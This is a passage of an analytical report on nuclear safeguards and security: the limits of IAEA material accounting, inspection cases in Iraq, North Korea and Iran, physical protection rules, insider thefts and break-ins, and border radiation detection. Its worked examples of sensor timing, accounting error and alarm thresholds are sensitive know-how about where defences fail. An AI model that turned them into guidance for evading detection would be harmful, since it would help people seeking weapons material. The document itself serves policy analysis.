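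The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the errors in the annual balance of a plant that size had a combined standard deviation of 1 percent of that flow, one standard deviation would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the balance would differ from zero by more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three.

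Inspectors who use the balance as an alarm must decide what false alarm rate to accept. If they accept 5 percent, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kilograms. A diversion of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to lower the measured loss as to raise it. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the diversion must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, which brings it to 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kilograms (33 significant quantities). Diverting 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to just over 6 percent. Detecting a diversion of that size with 95 percent confidence would require an annual error of about 0.03 percent.

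Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought the problem to a wider audience in his 1990 paper *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and attributes the IAEA's difficulty to both political and technical obstacles. J. E. Lovett took the opposite view of reprocessing plants that same year in *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective*, published in an American Physical Society newsletter (APS 1990).

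### Cameras and more frequent balances

The IAEA generally responds to this criticism that it does not depend on one material balance a year. It can calculate the balance more often and monitor the routes by which plutonium might leave.

More frequent balances make it much easier to detect a state that diverts plutonium all at once. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kilograms, so a 1 percent error is less than 7 kilograms and the detectable diversion falls from 263 kilograms to about 22, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Achieving this also depends on measuring the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, and the error in that measurement is no smaller for a monthly balance than for a yearly one. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) discussed new procedures for these in-process inventories and warned that automation and remote handling,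 which plants were adopting to save money and reduce workers' radiation doses, might make the material harder for inspectors to reach.

Slow removal remains much harder to detect. Someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would have a significant quantity within a year. If inspectors ran a separate test each month with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would get at least one alarm in 46 percent of years with no theft, and in about 53 percent of years with this theft. Analysts can do better by adding the months together and looking for a drift, provided the errors are independent and partly cancel out. But an instrument that always reads slightly high also produces a drift, and if all the error were of this kind, the uncertainty over the year would be 80 kilograms again.

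Seals and cameras can catch a diversion too small to show in the accounts, because seals reveal that a container was opened and cameras record a cask going through the wrong door. They probably make diversion a good deal riskier than the statistics alone suggest. How much riskier depends on whether the people who placed them thought of every route out of the building, and nobody can quantify that for comparison with the 263 kilograms.

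In 2004 an advisory group judged the IAEA's inspection criteria "basically sound" and gave priority to extending integrated safeguards, which combine the older measures with those of the Additional Protocol. NPEC objected that the agency should not pursue this at the expense of better accounting at declared plants. Both positions had merit, since states have both hidden material at undeclared sites and falsified their declarations.

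### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and before 1991 inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and reported nothing missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its officials also planned to take highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb from it, preferably before the inspectors noticed, but the war interrupted them.

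The inspectors' accounts of Iraq's declared fuel had been broadly correct, but they gave almost no information about whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) also place the move to integrated safeguards, and then to a "State-level concept", after 1991. Under the State-level concept, the IAEA plans its inspections around a country's whole nuclear programme instead of treating each plant separately.

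Detection worked in North Korea, at least at first. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing building, and laboratories estimated when the plutonium had been separated from the known rates at which some of its isotopes decay into other elements. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said had come from the same work.

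Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision but tested a nuclear explosive in 2006. The IAEA's inspectors had given an early warning, but other governments failed to make use of it.

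A more recent case suggests that nuclear material can stay hidden for a long time. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Syria's new government told the agency it had discovered several tons of undeclared nuclear material left by the Assad government. It took a change of government for inspectors to learn of the material. Its weight alone does not show how close any of it was to being usable in a weapon.

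### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors worked in Iran almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and sites, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had arranged to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

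The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's statements and how the plants had run in the past. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) likewise says the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

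Inspectors returned for a time, and by late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility that held nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed ones, where the enriched uranium had been. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that included plans to dilute the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum over three weeks later, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

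The situation had changed little by the agency's report of 13 November 2026. Rafael Grossi, its director general, wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". His inspectors could not verify the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, The Business Times reported. Seventeen months had passed without verification, while the agency's timeliness goal is one month. The inspectors also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens further attacks. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), Russia and China supported Iran's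 position at the November board meeting, while the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom argued that no country can suspend a safeguards agreement by itself.

None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that Grossi spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the stock was where it had been before the attacks. Satellite images from early in the year showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but such images do not show what a vehicle is carrying. Even if inspectors returned, they might not be able to establish whether any uranium had been diverted. If they found nine-tenths of the most enriched uranium, the missing tenth would still amount to about one significant quantity, and they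 would have to decide whether it was under rubble or somewhere else. They have also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has available for a hidden plant.

### What inspections contribute against theft

Safeguards help against terrorists mainly because they oblige a country to know what nuclear material it has. If a research reactor keeps a list of its fuel elements, the staff will notice a missing one at the next count, and the police can start looking for it. Inspectors' visits also give the operator a reason to keep the list accurate. This kind of accounting works best for fuel elements and sealed containers. At a large plant that handles material in bulk, an insider could remove a little at a time for years while the loss stayed within the measurement error.

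Inspectors do not test the guards or see most military stocks. The IAEA also applies its detection goal to each material balance area separately, which makes sense against a government but less so against a group that can buy from several thieves. Five thefts of 5 kilograms of uranium-235, each from a different country, would add up to a significant quantity, but inspectors could miss all five and still meet their goal in each place.

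## Physical protection of material, in rules and in the record of thefts and break-ins

Each country is responsible for preventing theft of the nuclear material on its territory, which the Foreign Service Journal (2026) calls a sovereign responsibility. International rules therefore oblige governments to protect the material but let each one decide how good the protection must be. Thefts and break-ins show how far protection can fall short in practice, even in the United States, which probably has the strictest rules of any country.

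### The Convention and its amendment

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. Its definitions, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), cover plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium of any grade, and natural uranium once it is no longer ore. They exclude plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, which engineers use as a heat source.

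The treaty originally required governments to guard material only during international transport, including storage along the way. Governments also had to make theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. The criminal provisions covered domestic material too, but a government could leave material stored at a research reactor unguarded without breaking the treaty.

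The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, traces the decision to amend the Convention to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments adopted the amendment on 8 July 2005, but it took effect only on 8 May 2016, after two-thirds of the parties had ratified it. The amendment extends the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also widens the list of crimes connected with smuggling and sabotage, according to the IAEA. Governments must also share what they know about sabotage and credible threats of it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

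More than 160 countries belong to the original Convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties to the amended version, and NTI (2026) counts 47 countries that have not ratified it.

A country's membership is weak evidence of how well any particular site is guarded. The amendment requires governments to apply twelve principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". These include having a competent regulator, assessing the threat and using several layers of defence. The amendment gives no figures for the strength of walls, the number of guards or their response time. No inspectors check compliance. Governments send the IAEA a description of their laws and meet at review conferences, the next of which is due in 2027.

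The Convention also excludes material for military use, which makes up most of the world's HEU.

### Guidance and the Security Council's resolution

More detailed advice is in INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection. The recommendations are not binding in themselves, but Bunn's *Beyond Crises* notes that many nuclear supply agreements refer to them, so a country that buys a reactor or its fuel may have to follow them under the contract. The IAEA last revised them in 2011, and WNTI's *Chair’s report* (2025) lists them among four basic security documents under revision.

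INFCIRC/225 and the Convention sort material into three categories by how useful it would be for a weapon. For unirradiated material, the main limits are:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | more than 500 g, less than 2 kg | more than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | more than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | more than 15 g, up to 1 kg |

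Category I begins at a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for HEU, so the strictest protection applies well before a store holds enough for a bomb. The guidance recommends that operators keep Category I material in a strengthened inner area within a fenced protected area and let nobody work alone with it. It also recommends that they test the site's defences at least once a year, for example with a mock attack.

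UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, binds every UN member, including those outside the Convention. Bunn reads it as legally requiring each country to provide "appropriate effective" security and accounting for any stockpiles it has, which would include military ones. But the Council did not define those words, and its committee relies mainly on governments' own reports, so two countries with very different guards could both claim to comply.

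### Detection, delay and response

American practice was once as loose as the treaties. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for private companies that held weapons-usable material, because it assumed they would protect such valuable material. Bunn describes photographs in government reports of the early 1970s. They show canisters with 48 kilograms of HEU unguarded on an airport trolley, and a building whose outer wall, the main barrier around its HEU, was thin enough to cut with tin snips. West Valley, a private reprocessing plant with enough plutonium for many bombs, had one guard during the day and none at night.

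The commission's first rules, issued in 1970, were weak. After Palestinian gunmen attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics, officials had to take seriously the threat of a well-armed group in the middle of a rich country. The commission tightened the rules in 1973 and asked Sandia National Laboratories to develop better protection. Sandia's engineers traced every path an attacker might take to a nuclear weapon, looked for ways to block each one, and found many gaps.

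By the end of the decade, American regulators required sites to be able to defeat the attackers described in a "design basis threat", a document that sets out what planners must assume, including the attackers' number, weapons, tools and inside help. If the document assumes four attackers, a site may pass every test and still be unable to stop eight.

Engineers then design for three functions. Detection means that a sensor reacts and a person confirms that the cause is an intruder. Delay is the time barriers add to the intruder's task, and response is the arrival of enough armed people to stop him. Delay counts only after detection, because a wall that takes an hour to cut through is little use if nobody knows someone is cutting it.

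Suppose that a gang wants to steal HEU from a vault. The times here are invented.

| Task | Seconds needed | Clock when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 30 | 30 |
| Cross the yard | 60 | 90 |
| Break through the building's wall | 150 | 240 |
| Open the vault | 300 | 540 |
| Collect the HEU | 60 | 600 |
| Get back out through the fence | 120 | 720 |

The guards need 60 seconds to check an alarm on camera and another 360 to reach the vault in force, a total of 420. If a sensor detects the gang coming through the fence at 30 seconds, the guards arrive at 450 seconds, while the gang is still working on the vault. If the only sensor is inside the vault and reacts when the door opens at 540 seconds, the guards arrive at 960, four minutes after the gang has left. Because the gang leaves at 720 seconds, the latest useful alarm is at 300. Extra sensors that detect the gang only after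 that point help an investigation but do not prevent the theft.

Suppose the site has sensors at the fence, the building's wall and the vault door, and the gang reaches all three before 300 seconds. If each sensor has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gang and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the chance of a timely alarm is 99.2 percent. But if one power failure would disable them all, and there is a 10 percent chance of that on any night, the chance of a timely alarm falls to about 89 percent. A fourth sensor on the same supply would barely raise it. The guards also have to win the fight. If they win four times in five, the whole system stops about 71 percent of such attacks (0.89 × 0.8).

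An insider can defeat this design without tampering with an alarm. If an employee leaves the vault unlocked, opening it takes 10 seconds instead of 300, and the gang leaves at 430 seconds. The fence sensor still works and the guards respond as quickly as before, but they arrive at 450 seconds, 20 seconds too late.

An insider working alone may not trigger an alarm. He has a pass for the gate and a reason to be in the vault, so his theft looks like ordinary work until he tries to carry material out or someone checks the inventory. Stopping insiders requires different measures, so sites vet employees, forbid anyone to be alone with the material, search people as they leave, and keep accounts accurate enough to show a small loss.

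### Thefts at Luch and Elektrostal

Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at Luch, a research and production plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. During 1992 he stole about 1.5 kilograms of HEU enriched to 90 percent, in roughly 25 small batches. Material accounting failed to reveal the thefts because the plant allowed for a loss of a few percent during processing, and Smirnov took advantage of that allowance. The exit also had no radiation detector, a basic check against theft by insiders.

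Even a fairly poor exit check might have caught the thief. If guards had a 1 in 10 chance of finding the uranium each time he left, and each search were independent, he would have had about a 7 percent chance (0.9²⁵) of getting past them 25 times. The true figure would be higher, because a hiding place that works once will probably work again, but even random searches would have made his method much riskier.

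Police found the uranium by accident in October 1992, when they arrested Smirnov at the Podolsk railway station while investigating stolen batteries. The plant had not discovered the theft. The case is missing from the IAEA's published list of confirmed HEU and plutonium incidents, which starts in 1993, although Bunn considers it well documented.

That list includes the Elektrostal theft, recorded as the arrest in Moscow in June 1995 of a man with 1.7 kilograms of HEU that he had stolen from a nuclear facility and intended to sell. Other public accounts name the facility as the fuel plant at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, describe the thief as an insider, and put the enrichment at about 21 percent. At that enrichment, which barely qualifies as HEU, the material contained about 0.36 kilograms of uranium-235, a Category III amount. The published record does not include how he got it past the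 gate, so we cannot tell whether someone skipped a search or no search was required. The plant's exit controls did not stop him, and the theft became public through his arrest.

Neither thief had to get past a fence or an armed guard, so better fences or guards would not have stopped them. These thefts are on record only because police caught the thieves, so they show how insiders can succeed but are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

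### The break-ins at Pelindaba and Y-12

Two teams of armed outsiders attacked Pelindaba, the South African site that stores hundreds of kilograms of HEU, on the night of 7 November 2007. By Bunn's account, one team got through a 10,000-volt security fence, disabled intrusion detectors and went to the emergency control centre, where they shot a worker after a struggle. They left after about 45 minutes inside, and the site's guards never engaged them.

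Detection failed at the perimeter, and the response failed after it. The alarm came from staff in the control centre, whom the attackers reached before any guard did. South African officials described the men as burglars and said the uranium had never been in danger. The attackers did not try to enter the HEU store, so the episode did not test its walls and locks. Nobody has publicly established who they were or what they wanted. Because they got past the detectors, many outside observers suspected that an insider had helped them.

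Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through a series of fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building where the United States stores much of its HEU. They painted slogans on the outside wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with a hammer. The sensors worked, but the Energy Department's inspector general reported the next month that guards had become used to false alarms and that a camera that might have shown them the intruders had been broken for about six months. Some officers heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The first guard to reach the activists was slow to treat them as intruders.

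The failure was therefore in the response and in assessment, which is the human half of detection. It came to light because the activists wanted people to know about it. A site with 100 false alarms a day would have 36,500 a year, probably with no real intruder among them, and guards would learn from experience to ignore the sensors. More sensitive equipment could make this worse by adding false alarms.

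The activists' break-in showed that the fences, sensors and large armed force at a site nicknamed the "Fort Knox of uranium" had not worked together on an ordinary night. It does not prove that thieves could have taken uranium, because the activists did not get into the building and had no tools for getting in quickly.

Bunn finds that security in earlier American history repeatedly improved after an incident or a hostile investigation, then declined as people grew complacent. In 1985, for example, a special team reviewed the Energy Department's sites and made 94 recommendations, which the department spent about $1.5 billion carrying out. Within a few years budgets were falling, and the department's security managers were warning that they could not adequately protect weapons and materials. Companies resisted nearly every new rule, and even objected when the commission first wanted a couple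 of armed guards on shipments of HEU and plutonium.

### Mock attacks, audits and peer reviews

A mock attack comes closest to measuring how well a site's protection performs. A team plays the attackers, the site's guards defend it, and umpires decide who would have won. The exercise can reveal problems that no document would show, such as slow radio communication, blocked lines of fire or confusion about who is in command. In tests at American power reactors between 1991 and 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission teams found significant weaknesses in nearly half the exercises, even though the operators had months of warning. Those tests concerned reactor sabotage, and the proportion may be different for theft from a vault.

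It is hard to avoid warning guards about an exercise, since a surprise one with realistic weapons could get someone killed. The guards on duty are therefore awake and expecting an attack, and sometimes they also know details of the plan. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios before a June 2003 exercise, which made the results unreliable.

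Sites also hold too few exercises to support much confidence in the results. If a site wins ten in a row, its chance of winning each one could still be as low as 74 percent, because a site with those odds would win all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰). At one exercise a year, ten would take a decade, and many of the guards would have changed by then. Planners also choose attackers who fit the design basis threat. Few exercises could reproduce Smirnov, whose theft took months and involved nothing that called for an armed response.

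Auditors check whether equipment and procedures exist and work when they visit, and they are good at finding gross gaps. Between 2005 and 2010, an American team visited a foreign site with a Category I quantity of HEU and found no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors, video surveillance or vehicle barriers. The country agreed to install them all, but builders were still working on the fence when congressional auditors came in 2010 and 2011. Bunn presents the case as proof of how much remained to be done years after September 11. But this is only one site, and nobody has published a random sample that could be used to estimate how common such gaps were.

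An auditor should catch a broken camera. The guards' habit of discounting alarms is harder to find, because people tend to follow procedures more carefully during an inspection. In 2014, Joan Rohlfing of NTI cited another example from news reports: guards at a British nuclear weapons facility had missed patrols because they were asleep.

The IAEA conducts peer reviews by sending foreign specialists through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service. They examine a country's regulations and usually visit a site to compare its practice with the guidance. A 2025 IAEA document states that these missions take place only at a government's request, and governments can keep the findings secret. A country that wants to hide weaknesses can therefore avoid review, so the number of missions measures willingness to take advice, which may accompany good security but doesn't prove it. Willingness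 can also fall. In its 2023 index, NTI found that 11 countries with weapons-usable material had regressed on the international assurances they gave about their security, while only Belarus and the United Kingdom had improved, by hosting peer reviews.

### The NTI Nuclear Security Index

NTI's index is the main public comparison of countries' nuclear security. The 2026 edition ranks the 22 countries that have at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material by how well they secure it against theft. Its indicators cover five areas: the amount of material and number of sites, security and control measures, support for global norms, national laws and capacity, and surrounding risks such as corruption and armed conflict. Researchers use only public information, much of it from laws and regulations. In earlier editions, NTI let governments comment on the preliminary results.

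The South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026) reported that the United States scored 66 out of 100 in 2026, down from 76. Russia fell seven points to 47, Iran scored 31, and North Korea came last with 25. The American fall is the largest for any country between editions. NTI attributes it mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence. It attributes Russia's fall to the end of important international cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material.

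These are reasonable concerns, but none of them measures how well a site is guarded. The commission regulates civilian nuclear sites, while the Energy Department is responsible for security at Y-12. A country's score can therefore drop by a record amount without any change in how it protects its largest stocks. The drop could still be an early warning, because a weaker regulator may lead to weaker security at civilian sites later.

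Scores can also rise because of new rules. The United Arab Emirates' score for security and control measures rose from 66 to 86 between 2023 and 2026, and Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* attributes this partly to stronger requirements for protecting facilities and vetting staff. Those rules may well have improved security, but researchers who read public documents cannot tell whether a supervisor vets staff properly. In 2026 NTI began giving additional credit to countries whose regulations require regular testing of security systems. This brings the index closer to measuring performance, though it still does not include the test results.

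Conversely, a country may do more than its rules require. NTI (2026) reports that 33 of 50 countries and areas require joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces such as the police, and 21 require them annually. It lists France among those with no such requirement, but French forces may still train together.

A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because some operators will save money by omitting a safeguard the law does not require, while a legal requirement may have little effect in practice. Low scores are concentrated in insider threat prevention, where the thefts at Luch and Elektrostal suggest they matter most. According to NTI, the median score for this among countries and areas with nuclear facilities was 34 in 2023, a record low. The 2026 edition still describes personnel measures as weak or absent.

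Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas require nuclear workers to report suspicious behaviour, although NTI says insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of theft or sabotage. Sabotage at the Doel power plant in Belgium in 2014 shut down a reactor and did about €30 million of damage. After seven years, investigators had confirmed that an insider was responsible but did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

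## Tests and field data on radiation detection at borders

Once someone has stolen fissile material from a plant, the next fixed obstacle is usually a radiation detector at a border. Oppenheimer did not expect much from detectors, and told a 1946 hearing that finding a smuggled bomb would take a screwdriver, to open every crate. The Atomic Energy Commission later sponsored a study of the problem, known as the Screwdriver Report, which is still classified. According to *Combating nuclear smuggling* (2019), a study of detection at seaports, the report concluded that detectors would work only at fairly short range and that shielding could defeat those that rely on the material's own radiation. Detectors have improved greatly since the 1950s, but both limits remain.

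### Gamma rays, neutrons and X-ray images

A radiation portal monitor has panels on either side of a traffic lane. As a lorry drives between them, the panels count the gamma rays (high-energy photons) and usually the neutrons that reach them, and an alarm sounds if the count passes a set threshold. The monitor is passive, meaning it only records incoming radiation and emits none. Some of the radiation it records is natural background. The signal from the cargo weakens quickly with distance, so large panels close to the lorry work best.

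Each isotope that emits gamma rays does so at characteristic energies, which a good enough detector can use to identify the isotope. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010), a briefing for US legislators, explains that most portal monitors cannot do this because they use a plastic that is cheap in large sheets but blurs the energies together. Germanium crystals separate the energies sharply, but they are small and expensive and need extreme cooling. A plastic monitor can therefore detect radioactive material in a lorry but often cannot identify it.

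Plutonium is easier to detect than highly enriched uranium (HEU). It emits many neutrons and ordinary freight emits very few, so a neutron alarm has few innocent explanations. HEU emits hardly any neutrons, its gamma rays are mostly weak, and the uranium itself absorbs many of them. Henderson writes in *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (2019) that passive systems cannot detect shielded threats and would miss even some unshielded ones. The absence of a portal alarm is therefore poor evidence that a container holds no HEU.

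Radiography is an active method: a machine sends X-rays or gamma rays through the container and records how much gets through. Uranium, plutonium and lead are very dense, so they stand out in the image, and a smuggler who adds shielding to hide the radiation makes the dense patch larger. Radiography and passive detection therefore partly cover each other's weaknesses. But an image does not prove that a dense object is nuclear, because plenty of harmless cargo is also dense.

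At most seaports, containers first pass through a radiation portal, which takes less than a minute. If the portal alarm sounds, an officer looks at how the radiation varied along the container and compares the pattern with the declared cargo. A load of granite should give a fairly even reading, while a sharp spike suggests a single hidden source. If that doesn't explain the alarm, the container goes to secondary inspection, where an officer checks it from outside with a handheld device that can identify isotopes. This takes about 20 minutes. Specialists may unpack the few containers whose alarms remain unexplained, which by one estimate takes five people about three hours.

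### Monitors abroad and at American ports

The US Energy Department's Second Line of Defense programme has equipped foreign border crossings, airports and seaports with detectors. The first line is the guards at nuclear sites. The related Megaports Initiative focused on large container ports. The host country ran the equipment, and the United States supported each Megaports installation for three years. The arrangement depended on good relations between governments. Russia, which had 45 percent of the Second Line of Defense sites, halted much of its nuclear security cooperation in 2014.

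At home, US Customs and Border Protection began installing portal monitors after the attacks of September 2001. It had 1,250 systems in October 2020, according to DHS OIG's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. An earlier audit, DHS OIG's *United States Customs and Border Protection's Radiation Portal Monitors at Seaports* (2013), counted 444 at seaports, enough to screen every container at the 22 busiest. More than 100 million vehicles pass through the monitors at US ports of entry, according to GAO's *How does homeland security combat weapons mass destruction*. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

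In 2005 President Bush created an office in Homeland Security to coordinate nuclear detection, and the following year Congress told it to develop a "global nuclear detection architecture" without defining the term. The office found 72 existing programmes in several departments and sorted them into three overlapping geographical layers: foreign territory, the border and the American interior. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* (2009) points out that much of the system lay outside the office's authority, so the architecture was mostly a way of finding gaps in other agencies' work.

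In 2022 GAO asked the office that inherited this task to restart its analysis of gaps, and in December 2025 the office provided a plan for doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) describes how Congress dismantled the office a few months later in the 2026 appropriations act. The portal monitors went to Customs and Border Protection, the architecture to the Secretary's office and most of the research to another part of the department. The administration's 2027 budget proposes moving the architecture again, to the agency that protects computer networks and infrastructure.

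### Why almost every alarm is a nuisance alarm

Many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive, including granite, ceramics, fertiliser, bananas and cat litter. Hospitals and factories also ship radioactive sources legally. An alarm set off by such cargo is called a nuisance alarm, meaning that the monitor has worked correctly but there is no threat.

Henderson puts US container traffic at about 50,000 a day. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using data from more than thirty countries, calculated that portal monitors at seaports alarm on just over 1.5 percent of traffic. At that rate, American ports would have 750 alarms a day, or about 274,000 a year. If smugglers sent one container of fissile material a year and the monitors had an even chance of detecting it, the chance that any given alarm came from that container would be about 1 in 550,000. With perfect monitors, it would be 1 in 274,000.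 Even then, an officer who dealt with ten alarms a shift for 220 shifts a year would work for about 125 years, on average, before encountering an alarm caused by smuggled fissile material.

Most of the sorting happens in secondary inspection, where 750 inspections a day at 20 minutes each would take 250 hours of officers' time. Even if the handheld devices cleared all but 1 in 1,000 of the harmless containers inspected, specialists would still have to unpack about 274 a year to find one smuggled load. If the alarm rate were 10 percent, there would be 5,000 alarms a day, and inspecting them all would take more than 200 officers working eight-hour shifts.

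Ports can reduce this burden by raising the alarm threshold, but they then miss more weak sources. In a simplified example, suppose that readings from harmless containers follow a bell curve and 1.5 percent of these containers set off an alarm. A weak source that adds two standard deviations to the reading would be detected 43 percent of the time. Raising the threshold enough to eliminate 78 percent of nuisance alarms would cut that detection rate to 24 percent. Safeguards inspectors face the same tradeoff when they decide how much missing plutonium should trigger an alarm.

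Better analysis of the readings can partly avoid this trade-off. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2016) developed new settings for the existing American monitors and reported that alarms had fallen by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) describes the change as improving the distinction between natural radioactivity and threats, so the new settings did more than raise the alarm threshold. But a fall in alarms does not by itself show how well the monitors would detect HEU, and nearly all alarms would still be nuisance alarms. With 165 alarms a day instead of 750, even a monitor that missed no threats would produce some 60,000 nuisance alarms for each real one.

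### How seaports handle their alarms

*Combating nuclear smuggling* is unusual in drawing on accounts from the people who run these systems. Its researchers interviewed officials and shipping companies and, in September and October 2015, sent an anonymous survey to an international network of practitioners. They received 36 responses, which covered every region of the world, though many respondents skipped questions. The sample is too small and self-selected to give reliable percentages for the world's ports, but it shows how much practice differs.

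Thirteen respondents reported how much imported cargo went through detectors. Six put it above 80 percent and four below 20 percent. Most of the ports with low coverage were small. Only 14 respondents said that their systems covered transshipments, containers that move from one ship to another without entering the country. Nine of 21 respondents reported nuisance alarms on more than 10 percent of cargo, far above the Oak Ridge average, and three reported them on less than 1 percent. Differences in cargo and alarm thresholds may each explain part of this variation.

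Worryingly, twelve of 25 respondents said that the main consideration in setting thresholds was meeting a target alarm rate, while only eight said that it was the material they wanted to detect. Ports compete for shipping on speed, so they have a commercial reason to keep the target low. When a port sets its threshold this way, the number of alarms it is willing to handle determines how well it can detect HEU.

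Practice after an alarm varied just as much. Four of 21 respondents said fewer than 1 percent of alarms led to a secondary inspection, three said more than 90 percent did, and seven did not know. Where secondary inspections are rare, officers must be clearing nearly all alarms by comparing the reading with the shipping documents. This may be enough to find a dangerous industrial source, which five of 24 respondents gave as their system's only purpose. It works much less well against someone who hides fissile material in a shipment of legitimately radioactive goods.

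Six respondents said their systems had found special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. This suggests the monitors can detect at least some of it in practice. The researchers could not learn the quantities or circumstances, so the answers are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform against a smuggler who had prepared for it.

### Covert tests and new monitors

In December 2005, two teams of investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) drove small radioactive sources into the United States, one across the northern border and one across the southern. The portal monitors alarmed both times. Officers stopped and questioned the teams, then let them in because of forged papers, including a counterfeit Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence that the officers could not check. In a report the next year, GAO recommended that Customs and Border Protection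 develop a way to verify such licences. Two crossings are too few to establish a detection rate, and the sources were much easier to detect than highly enriched uranium. But the test revealed a weakness that better detectors would not fix, because anyone with a convincing explanation for an alarm could still get through.

The government tried to improve the detector with the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, which could identify isotopes as a lorry drove through. In theory, it would immediately rule out harmless sources such as granite and cat litter and make most secondary inspections unnecessary. The early trials were flawed. In 2007 GAO told Congress that the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which ran the programme, had let the manufacturers practise on almost all the materials in the formal tests and adjust their machines to them. The guards at Y-12 who saw the attack scenarios before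 an exercise had a similar advantage. According to Security Debrief, GAO also criticised the official report on another round of trials as "potentially misleading" because it did not fully disclose the limits of the results.

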